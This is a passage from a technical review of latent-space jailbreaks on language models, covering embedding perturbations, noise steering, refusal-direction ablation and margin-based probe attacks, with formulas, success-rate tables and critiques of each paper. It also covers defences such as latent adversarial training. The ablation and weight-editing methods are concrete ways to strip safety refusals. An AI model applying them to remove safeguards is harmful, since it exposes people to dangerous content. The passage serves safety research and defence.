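A rough information-theoretic estimate suggests that an attack's success rate could be the same whether the model had learned the harmful answer well or barely at all. Specifying one random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. In Fort's experiment, perturbing one vector made the model produce about 62 of 124 random tokens correctly, or about 970 bits. For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the attacker has to supply only about 30 bits if the model already gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about 660 if it gives each a probability of 0.1. If bits are interchangeable, one vector could plausibly supply either amount.

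A latent attack that targets a complete y_harm reveals less about the model than one that targets only an opening. With only an opening as the target, the loss does not reward δ for encoding the rest of the answer, so any harmful detail that follows is better evidence of the model's own knowledge, provided someone checks that it is harmful.

### What the model writes after the opening

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues checked whether the model still refused after producing the target opening. They took its answer from the first attack step at which the opening appeared and searched it for refusal phrases such as "Sorry". On Llama-2, 54 per cent of these answers contained no refusal phrase when the attack used one extra vector, 59 per cent with five and 69 per cent with twenty. The others had apparently begun to comply and then refused. On Mistral and Vicuna, which have weaker safety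 tuning, at least 93 per cent contained no refusal phrase.

The Llama-2 figures are not far above those of Zhu and colleagues, who attacked the same model with GCG and judged 47 per cent of its non-refusing answers harmful. Phrase matching is also the more lenient test, because it counts any nonsense without a refusal as a success. When the opening first appears, the perturbation may therefore do little more than a successful suffix.

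Schwinn and colleagues then kept optimising and checked the answer at twenty points in all, counting a request as a success if any of the twenty answers passed. The success rate on Llama-2 rose to 89 per cent with one vector and 100 per cent with twenty vectors. In the published version, they replaced phrase matching with the HarmBench judge, kept the best-of-twenty rule, and reported 100 per cent on every model, including two defended with circuit breakers. These rates are good estimates of how often a persistent attacker can succeed, but they overstate how reliably any single perturbation works.

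The evaluation also leaves some doubt about how much δ contributed. Both versions describe generating 100 tokens after the request, the extra vectors and the target. If the program inserted the target at the start of the answer, the success rate combines the effect of δ with that of prefilling, which removes direct refusals even without δ.

Schwinn and colleagues assessed the quality of the answers using perplexity and a classifier for toxic language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a language model can predict the text well. All the models wrote text with lower perplexity under attack than without it. This suggests that the attacks did not make the text incoherent, but it doesn't rule out repetition, which also lowers perplexity and which they had observed in 2023. Toxicity scores were significantly higher under attack for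 Llama-2 and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. As they acknowledge in the preprint, the classifier detects abusive wording and often misses subtler harm.

They also found more toxic answers at lower values of the attack loss, which seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a lower prefix loss didn't bring more success. However, they plot the number of toxic answers in each range of the loss, not the share of answers in that range that were toxic. If most answers had a low loss, most toxic answers would too, even if loss and toxicity were unrelated. In one of their printed examples, a request about murder received an answer about fraud. They did not check whether any of the answers were correct.

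### One perturbation for many requests

An attacker can make it much harder for δ to contain the answers by optimising one δ for many requests at once. Schwinn and colleagues call this a universal attack. For N requests x₁ to x_N, each with its own affirmative opening y₁ to y_N, the loss is

L(δ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, δ).

Optimising one vector across many requests is a strict test because, by Fort's formula, a single extra vector shared by 130 training requests could control only one or two arbitrary tokens per request in Llama-2. The vector has to exploit something the requests have in common, such as the model's tendency to refuse them. Requests held out of the optimisation are an even stricter test.

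In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues trained a shared perturbation on 130 requests and tested it on the remaining three quarters of the dataset. Its success rate reached 93.6 per cent after 90 iterations, while fine-tuning the same model to remove its safety training reached 88.8 per cent after 50. They measured the attack's success by phrase matching, so the 93.6 per cent includes any answer that avoided the listed refusals. In the published version, they trained on half of HarmBench's standard requests, tested on the other half and scored the answers with the HarmBench judge. The shared attack matched fine-tuning after 9 iterations and reached 91.6 per cent after 20. This result is stronger because the judge at least assesses the content of the answer.

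The comparison with fine-tuning is less secure. The fine-tuning rate is 88.8 per cent in both versions, although the requests, the split and the stated judge all changed. This could be a coincidence, or the authors could have carried over the old figure. The fine-tuning baseline was also modest, with 100 harmful examples and 50 training steps, and an iteration of one method doesn't necessarily involve the same work as an iteration of the other. The attack did need less memory and no examples of harmful answers. It is reasonable to conclude that removing a model's refusals this way is about as easy as a light fine-tune, but not that it is more effective than fine-tuning in general.

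In the preprint, attacks from the final iteration were consistently less successful than earlier ones. With the same 130 training requests, the final success rates on Llama-2 were 90, 89 and 67 per cent for one, five and twenty vectors. The 93.6 per cent figure therefore comes from partway through a run, and part of the lead over fine-tuning may come from choosing when to stop. The decline also fits the view that the prefix loss is misspecified, since fewer answers passed even though longer optimisation should have made the openings more probable.

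A shared vector can also help an attacker who needs a text prompt. Schwinn and colleagues found that rounding the optimised vectors to the nearest real tokens didn't work. But when they asked the perturbed Llama-2 to write jailbreak prompts for held-out requests, 43.6 per cent of attacks succeeded with up to 200 prompts per request. Without the perturbation, the model generally declined to write any. LARGO, a 2025 attack, optimises a latent vector and has the model turn it into readable text.

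An attacker doesn't have to optimise a shared vector at all, since attacks along the refusal direction compute one from the model's own activations.

### Content that the target does not contain

The most direct way to answer the objection is to test for specific facts that do not appear in the target. Schwinn and colleagues did this with a version of Llama-2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 generate 55 questions with short answers, along with affirmative openings that didn't reveal those answers, and reviewed the results by hand. The original Llama-2 answered 34.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and the model trained to forget answered 3.6 per cent. The best attack raised the second model's score to 30.9 per cent.

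The attack had many more chances than the original model, so this result is not clear evidence that it recovered almost all of the lost knowledge. It received credit if the right answer appeared in any of its attempts, and Schwinn and colleagues read out text from intermediate layers as well as the last. With the last layer alone, the best rate in the preprint was 25.5 per cent, lower than the 27.8 per cent reached by randomly sampling 100 answers per question with no perturbation.

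In an appendix to the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues give a fairer comparison, the average success rate of a single attempt. It was 3.6 per cent for random sampling and 9.7 per cent for attacks that had produced the affirmative opening, so the perturbation made a correct answer nearly three times as likely. This is still evidence of surviving knowledge, but the increase is much smaller than the recovery from 3.6 to 30.9 per cent.

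The results also suggest that δ did not supply the answers. If it had, a larger δ should have worked better, but the success rate for single-question attacks fell from 25.5 per cent with one vector to 20 per cent with twenty. Very large perturbations led to less fluent text and fewer correct answers. Shared perturbations did better than individual ones, and a shared attack trained on a quarter of the questions still reached 28.6 per cent on the rest.

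Schwinn and colleagues found something similar on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented people. They trained Llama-2 on these facts and then trained it to forget them. The attack's target was the same uninformative opening for every question. Under attack, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The facts are fictional, so general knowledge can't explain the gain, but having several attempts per question probably explains some of it.

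Their test for memorised training data is weaker. They optimised one perturbation to help Llama-3-8B continue 527 sentences from the first Harry Potter book and then tried it on 100 others. The overlap with the real continuations rose from 0.11 to 0.22. But here the targets did contain text from the book, so δ may have made the model more likely to use the characters' names and the author's style, which would raise the overlap on any page, memorised or not. Repeating the test with a novel published after the model's training would show how much of the gain comes from names and style.

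### Bounds and random noise

The usual reply to the objection that δ may contain the answer is to bound δ, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The bound limits the perturbation's length, whereas Fort's formula depends on the number of coordinates, and a short vector can still point in a great many directions. A tight enough bound must eventually reduce t_max, since δ = 0 changes nothing, but Fort didn't measure how fast this happens.

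Gu and colleagues fix the size of the perturbation by a formula. In their Activation Steering Attack (ASA), they take a vector δ and rescale it to match the activation h at the attacked layer:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. They then replace h with h + δ′.

The formula implies that the resulting changes are large, although the paper describes them as small. A vector with d coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ has squared length d(μ² + σ²), so δ′ is exactly as long as h. If the mean is close to zero, a random δ′ is almost perpendicular to h, and adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The rescaling does prevent an even larger disturbance. The average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers rose from about 900 to more than 600,000 without it, but was about 700 with it.

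In the basic version of ASA, δ is random noise, which the program adds before the model generates each new token. This clearly answers the objection, because noise that doesn't depend on the request can't contain instructions for carrying it out. Any harmful instructions the model writes under such noise must therefore come from the model itself. The attacker can choose the best of 28 layers in a model such as Qwen-2.5-7B, but that choice provides less than five bits of information.

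Gu and colleagues tested 100 AdvBench requests on every layer of twelve models. Their two main measures are the share of requests for which the attack succeeded on at least one layer and the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. The table gives both for four models. Its last two columns show results from attacks that replaced the noise with one gradient step computed from a harmful opening or from a refusal.

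| Model (any layer / best layer) | Random noise | Gradient from a harmful opening | Gradient from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% / 55% | 100% / 73% | 76% / 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% / 45% | 100% / 74% | 73% / 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% / 69% | 99% / 64% | 92% / 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% / 41% | 99% / 82% | 83% / 49% |

The any-layer rates probably overstate how often the attacks worked. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on only 79 per cent of a sample of unperturbed answers, though this was better than GPT-4 or DeepSeek-v3. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless answers, independently at each of 28 layers, the any-layer rate would be 76 per cent even if no attack had worked. Its mistakes on similar answers are probably correlated, so the true inflation should be smaller, but the best-layer rates are more reliable. They still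 suggest that noise alone obtains a harmful answer to nearly half of the requests on the two safety-tuned models. The judge was told to count irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe, so if it followed this instruction, broken text shouldn't explain the result.

### What the likelihood probe measures

Gu and colleagues measure how a perturbation affects safety using the negative log-probability of the model's original response, which they call the negative log-likelihood (NLL). An untargeted attack on a refused request raises this same loss. They prefer it to a fixed harmful target because nobody has to write one and the same measure applies to every model and request. Random noise increased the NLL, and the gradient version increased it further.

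These results show that the perturbations move the model away from its refusal, but, as with any untargeted loss, the new output may be nonsense. The probe is useful for finding sensitive layers, but a judge still has to confirm that the output is harmful.

The gradient version again uses a target, in this case a short harmful opening. It uses the sign of the gradient of that opening's cross-entropy, and it raised the best-layer rate substantially over noise on both safety-tuned models. The size of the gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is uncertain because the noise results depend on the random seed. The seed Gu and colleagues used for their main results gave a best-layer rate of about 41 per cent, while two others gave 56 and 65 per cent. The gradient version's 82 per cent is a smaller improvement over those two.

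Another problem is that the printed formula adds the gradient of the harmful opening's loss, which would make that opening less probable. The formula is most likely missing a minus sign, since harmful openings mostly did better than noise and refusals mostly did worse. If so, the perturbations in the last column push the model towards refusing, yet they still count as successful on at least one layer for 73 to 92 per cent of requests. At this size, perturbations in almost any direction seem to produce some answers that the judge labels harmful. The choice of target affects the best-layer rates more clearly than the any-layer rates.

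Gu and colleagues also combined the noise with GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone succeeded on 14 per cent of requests and the combination on 93 per cent. Noise alone reached 96 per cent in the main experiment, so GCG may have added nothing. The answers in the combined test were also only 20 tokens long, little more than an opening.

### Training on noisy activations

The defence that Gu and colleagues propose, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), applies the same noise during fine-tuning. They first collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and called the collection ASABench. They used 60 per cent for training and kept the rest for testing. For each training case, the program adds fresh noise at the vulnerable layer, and the developer minimises

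L_LAPT = −log p(y | x, δ′),

where y is the model's original safe response.

This objective is much simpler than the ones used in latent adversarial training. It has a toward term but no term pushing away from a harmful completion, and it involves no inner search for δ′. Training lasted only 20 steps. To preserve general ability, Gu and colleagues then averaged the weights of the trained and original models, giving the trained weights a share λ of at most one half. They chose the largest λ that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of the original model's.

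| Model | Attack success at the most vulnerable layer | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 0.1 |

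Attack success fell on every model, by half or more on three of them, and neighbouring layers improved too. The result was weakest on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also had the lowest λ. That model kept 90 per cent of its original weights in the average, so the weak result may be due more to the averaging than to the training.

Gu and colleagues tested LAPT with the same kind of noise they used in training, and they report no results against the gradient version of their attack. Robustness to random directions is a much weaker property than robustness to the worst direction, which an attacker with the weights can search for.

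Gu and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of harmful requests from outside ASABench. On HEx-PHI, the share of unsafe answers fell from 63 to 16 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 37 to 33 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AdvBench requests they had not used before, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent for Qwen and from 45.5 to 44.5 per cent for Llama. They don't specify whether they applied a perturbation in these tests. If they didn't, the 45.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the extremely low rate of unsafe answers they report for the same Llama model, unperturbed, on the first 100 AdvBench requests.

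## Experiments that suppress the refusal direction

An attacker can also suppress the model's internal signal for refusal instead of optimizing for a particular completion. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by computing one vector from a model's activations and erasing it from the residual stream. Their method needed no gradients, examples of harmful answers or separate search for each request. It lowered refusal rates and elicited harmful answers in thirteen safety-tuned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

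### The direction and its ablation

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. For one layer and one position, let μ_harm be the average activation on the harmful instructions and μ_benign the average on the harmless ones. The difference in means is

r = μ_harm − μ_benign.

Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best prevented refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing little else. This vector is the refusal direction. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length one, ablation replaces every activation h, at every layer and position, with

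h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂.

In the notation for latent attacks, the perturbation δ is −(r̂·h) r̂. Its size has no fixed bound and depends on how much of r̂ the activation contained.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (−1, −2). Their difference is r = (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request with activation (5, 0) has a component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 4 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (1.8, −2.4). The component along r̂ is now zero, and the component at right angles to r̂ is still 3.

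Adding the refusal direction r at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker can make the ablation permanent by removing r̂ from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests. On Llama-2 7B, it succeeded on 80 per cent without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the request) and 23 per cent with the default one. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the rates were 63 and 4 per cent. On three Qwen models, they were between 75 and 84 per cent with or without the system prompt. An attacker who holds the weights can drop the system prompt, so the rates without it are the better measure of risk. But the refusals that returned with the system prompt must have had some other source than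 r̂, because the modified model could no longer represent it.

The edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

### Ablation as a step to a probe's boundary

Arditi and colleagues found that ablation works but didn't explain why removing exactly this much of r̂ should be the right amount. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, treat ablation as an attack on a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from an activation:

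φ(h) = w·h + b.

Here w has length one, and the probe predicts refusal when the score is positive. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions. For a point on the refusal side, the score is also the distance to the boundary, and the shortest way there runs straight along w:

h′ = h − φ(h) w.

If w = r̂ and b = 0, this is the ablation formula. Ablation is therefore the smallest change that stops this probe from predicting refusal. In the example it moves the activation by 4, and every other point on the boundary is farther away. The gradient of the score is w everywhere, so a single step replaces the many rounds of projected gradient descent. (Piras and colleagues ignore the effect of a change at one layer on the probes at later layers, which would require backpropagation.)

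The account depends on b = 0, which puts the boundary through the origin, but training does not guarantee that the origin lies between refused and answered requests. In the example, the harmful and harmless averages have components of 3 and −2 along r̂, so a boundary at zero separates them. If every activation shifted by −5 along r̂, the averages would be −2 and −7, and ablation would move the harmful request from −1 to 0, farther from the harmless requests. If every activation shifted by +20 instead, ablation would move the request from 24 to 0, far past the harmless average of 18.

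Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, had already found a model where this mattered. Ablation made an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network and not a transformer, write meaningless characters, and its activations suggested that the intervention was too strong. Their correction gives the activation the component of the harmless average instead of zero:

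h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + (r̂·μ_benign) r̂.

This moves the activation from (5, 0) to (0.2, −3.6), where its component along the refusal direction is −2. With this change, the RWKV model wrote fluent text. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and found that moving the component slightly past the harmless average worked best. Their judge assessed only whether the model had refused, so the experiments are evidence that the method controls refusal, not that it produces harmful content.

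### Going past the boundary

An activation on the boundary is where the probe is least certain. If the scores are log-odds, the probe gives a refusal probability of one half there. The probe is also only an approximation of whatever makes the model refuse, so a small error in its position would leave some activations on the wrong side. Piras and colleagues therefore add a margin m:

h′ = h − (φ(h) + m) w.

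With m = 2, the example again ends at (0.2, −3.6), and the refusal probability falls from 0.98 to 0.12, whereas ablation would leave it at 0.5. These probabilities are more a convenient scale than a measurement, because the scores are not true log-odds when w is rescaled to length one.

Controlled Latent-space Evasion (CLE) fits a separate probe, with its own b, at each layer. The projective version, CLE-P, moves every token's activation to the same distance past the boundary. The additive version, CLE-A, computes the shift once, at the last token before the answer, and adds that vector at every position.

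Their comparison includes four other latent attacks. The first ablates the difference in means. The second instead uses a direction fitted by gradient descent, as described in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025). The third ablates several directions and was introduced in *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as CLE. The fourth, promotion steering, removes the component along a learned vector and then adds the vector itself. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests, in per cent.

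| Model | Difference in means | Several directions | Fitted direction | Promotion steering | CLE-P | CLE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2 | 59 | 1 | 1 | 87 | 95 |
| Llama-3 8B | 72 | 88 | 32 | 0 | 90 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 52 | 77 | 53 | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 82 | 82 | 61 | 0 | 87 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 9 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 81 | 83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64 | 81 | 77 | 11 | 86 | 86 |
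| Phi-3.5-mini | 82 | 81 | 80 | 29 | 86 | 91 |
| Phi-4 15B | 1 | 57 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 96 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87 | 82 | 6 | 26 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 92 | 97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 57 | 79 | 40 | 0 | 85 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67 | 53 | 14 | 8 | 96 | 100 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 96 | 95 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 99 |
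| Mean | 47 | 63 | 26 | 9 | 88 | 92 |

Piras and colleagues also tested the nine instruction-tuned models with two attacks that optimise a prompt for each request. GCG had an average success rate of 26 per cent, and SAA, an adaptive search that starts from a fixed template, averaged 68 per cent.

Both versions of CLE beat every other latent attack on every model, but some of the reported gaps are probably too large. On Llama-2 7B, Piras and colleagues report a 2 per cent success rate for ablation. Arditi and colleagues, also using a HarmBench judge, had measured 23 per cent with the system prompt and 80 per cent without it. CLE-A's reported lead over ablation is 93 points, but it would be 15 against the 80 per cent figure. Similarly, GCG reached 2 per cent on Llama-3 8B, where Geisler and colleagues had reported 35 per cent with the ordinary prefix loss. Piras and colleagues also tuned CLE's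 settings but ran the baselines with their defaults. When they tuned the baselines too, on four models where the baselines had done relatively well, CLE-A averaged 91 per cent and the best alternative, which uses several directions, averaged 80 per cent.

The better evidence for moving activations past the boundary comes from tests that vary only the distance. In one, success was near zero when activations stopped at the boundary and rose steadily as they moved beyond it. Replacing CLE's probes with difference-in-means probes also lowered success, so part of CLE's advantage comes from a better-placed boundary.

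A larger margin can weaken the attack. CLE-A usually worked best with a larger margin than CLE-P, so Piras and colleagues tried CLE-P with CLE-A's margins on ten models. Its average success rate fell from 88 to 64 per cent. On Llama-2 7B, where the margin roughly doubled, success fell from 87 to 28 per cent, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 58 to 29 per cent. The probe's refusal score was lower than with the original margin, but the attack was weaker, most likely because the model could no longer write sensible answers.

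Even at the chosen margins, CLE reduces models' capabilities more than Arditi and colleagues' edit appeared to. CLE-P lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 3.5 points, and CLE-A lowered it by 4.9. On the Mistral model with circuit breakers, CLE-A cut ARC accuracy from 77 to 54 per cent. Piras and colleagues read all of that model's answers that the judge had counted as successes and found them coherent and relevant to the request. They do not report checking the other fourteen models' answers in this way.

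The direction seems to generalize to requests unlike those used to find it. Without further tuning, CLE-A succeeded on 92 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts, which include role-play and indirect requests, averaged over 13 models. Ablation succeeded on 58 per cent. Some of these prompts may work without any perturbation, but the comparison doesn't include an unperturbed baseline. On harmful requests in Italian and Chinese, CLE-A succeeded on 54 and 52 per cent with probes fitted only on English, while ablation succeeded on 18 and 16 per cent.

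### Refusal-direction losses for prompts

An attacker who can only send text can still change a model's activations indirectly by adding a suffix. Arditi and colleagues examined one successful suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, or with a random one of the same length, the activations before the answer aligned strongly with the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless requests. It also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the direction from the request to the suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the suffix property that best predicts success on other requests or models is how far the suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction.

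These findings suggest optimising the suffix against the direction itself. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024) had already used a concept vector to guide attacks through prompts as well as internal vectors. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, July 2026) kept GCG's search but replaced its output loss with five losses on the refusal direction. Let s(l, p) = r̂·h(l, p) be the component along r̂ at layer l and position p. Four of the losses average s² over different sets of layers and positions, so they reach their minimum when s is zero, the value that ablation also produces. The fifth is s itself, which can keep falling below zero.

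One suffix per loss was trained on Llama-2 7B for 200 steps and tested on other requests. The success rates below come from three measures: the absence of standard refusal phrases, the Llama Guard safety classifier, and the HarmBench judge.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with the usual fixed opening | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| s² at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
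| s at one layer and position | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| s² at one layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| s² at one position, all layers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| s² at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Ablation, without a suffix | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing the refusal direction everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single site, and that refusal may therefore be spread across the network. They also say the broader loss may just give the search a better gradient. Suppressing the direction everywhere scored higher on refusal phrases and Llama Guard, but the single site did better on HarmBench, with 4 per cent against 1. Phrase matching is unreliable here because it counts 39 per cent of answers as successes when there is no attack, though neither judge rated any of those answers harmful. According to the judges, all five losses mostly produced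 answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. Pushing the component along the refusal direction past zero didn't help either, although a short search over tokens may never have brought it close to zero.

The abstract adds that larger models resisted both kinds of attack within the compute available. The experiment behind this claim tested four sizes of Gemma 3 with Soft-GCG, a faster continuous version of GCG that aims for the usual fixed opening, and used no refusal-direction loss. Measured by phrase matching, the success rate fell from 58 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 34 per cent at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. (The 270-million-parameter model scored 100 per cent, but its answers had become incoherent.) Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. But on Gemma 3 12B, Piras and colleagues succeeded on 67 per cent of requests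 with ordinary ablation and on all of them with CLE-A. Resisting a short search for a suffix is a much weaker form of robustness than resisting an attacker who can change the model's activations.

### One direction or several

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) defines a vector for each harmful request, its activation minus the harmless average, so the difference in means, r, is the average of these vectors. Erasing r removes most of what the vectors share if they point in nearly the same direction, but much of the signal survives if they spread out. The paper claims that training on varied refusal openings can weaken ablation by spreading the vectors out.

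Wollschläger and colleagues searched for additional directions. They adjusted a vector r by gradient descent until it met three conditions: the model answers harmful requests when the program ablates r, refuses harmless ones when the program adds r, and otherwise behaves as before on harmless requests when the program ablates r. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

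r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller Qwen models.

A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. If refusal depended on a single direction t, ablating a direction at 45 degrees to t would still remove half of the component along t, which could be enough to prevent some refusals. Even perpendicular directions may affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

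They therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several nearly independent directions that clearly worked better than a random vector when ablated, although each new direction worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each direction added to the ablation, and with four it was higher than when ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

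This is good evidence that a single direction doesn't carry the whole refusal signal, but Wollschläger and colleagues measured independence only at the last token of the prompt. They also fitted every direction to the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Different refusal directions may still have a lot in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly. Adding different directions produced similar refusal rates and mainly changed how the model phrased its refusals. A large component shared by the directions, along with smaller separate ones, would explain why ablating a single vector often suppresses refusal but sometimes fails.

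Piras and colleagues found that ablating several directions beat ablating one by 16 points on average, but did worse on five of the fifteen models. CLE, which uses only one direction at each layer, beat both. The number of directions seems to matter less than how well each one separates refused from answered requests and how far the attack moves the activation.

### Compared with a fixed completion

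A loss on the refusal direction needs no target text, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how a model would phrase its compliance. The objective therefore can't be overconstrained the way "Sure, here is" was for Llama-3. The loss also largely avoids the objection that δ might contain the answer, because the attacker computes the direction once, from averages over many requests, and only the length of the step depends on the individual request.

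An attacker who suppresses the refusal direction has no control over what replaces the refusal. The direction offers more guidance than an untargeted loss on y_safe, because moving against it takes the activation towards the region of harmless requests rather than to any region where refusals are improbable. But a low projection onto the direction does not guarantee that the answer will be coherent or harmful. This objective is therefore not consistent either, as the results with CLE-P at larger margins show.

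It also assumes that the probe tracks refusal. Arditi and colleagues caution that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The training data can't be used to tell which, because both Arditi and colleagues and Piras and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so harm and refusal always occur together. If the direction partly encodes harm, ablating it could stop the model from interpreting a request as dangerous, and the model might then give an innocent answer.

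Direct comparisons between the two objectives are few and mostly small. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) ran GCG on 22 requests with either the usual fixed target string or a target in activation space. As scored by the HarmBench judge, the activation target raised successes from 3 to 6 on Gemma-2 2B and lowered them from 11 to 9 on Qwen3 1.7B. Under phrase matching, successes on Gemma rose from 8 to 20, another sign that avoiding a refusal is much easier than getting a harmful response.

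Wollschläger and colleagues used target completions to fit their directions, which allows a comparison for latent attacks. For each harmful request, the target was the first 30 tokens that the model itself wrote under ordinary ablation. Ablating the fitted direction jailbroke models about as often as ablating the difference in means, and the loss in TruthfulQA scores was 40 per cent smaller on average. Piras and colleagues found the fitted direction much less successful, at 26 per cent against 47 per cent for the difference in means. Tuning it on four models raised its average success rate on them only from 59 to 61 per cent. Target text therefore has no clear advantage for finding a direction that stops refusals, though it may help to find one with fewer side effects.

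## Training experiments: what robustness the objectives bring

Models trained against latent perturbations resist text attacks better than the models they started from, and the training takes far less compute than training on adversarial prompts. It is harder to tell how much of this robustness depends on the inner attacker's loss, because the most direct evidence is a single comparison on one model between an attacker optimized to elicit a harmful answer and one optimized only to avoid the refusal.

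### Targeted LAT on Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues used Mistral-7B to write new harmful requests modelled on those in AdvBench. To keep the training set varied, they grouped the requests by similarity and kept one from each group. They paired each request they kept with a refusal and a harmful completion. Ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset served as the benign requests.

The baseline was plain refusal training, which already has a toward term and an away term but uses no perturbation. The full method perturbs the token embeddings, as CAT does, and the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

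They tested the finished models with direct requests and five attacks: prefilling, PAIR, AutoPrompt, GCG, and GCG combined with many-shot jailbreaking. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. AutoPrompt is a gradient-guided search over tokens, and GCG is its better-known successor. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with examples of an assistant complying. The table gives the success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored with StrongREJECT and averaged over three training runs, followed by three measures of ordinary performance.

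| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
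| Compliance with benign requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

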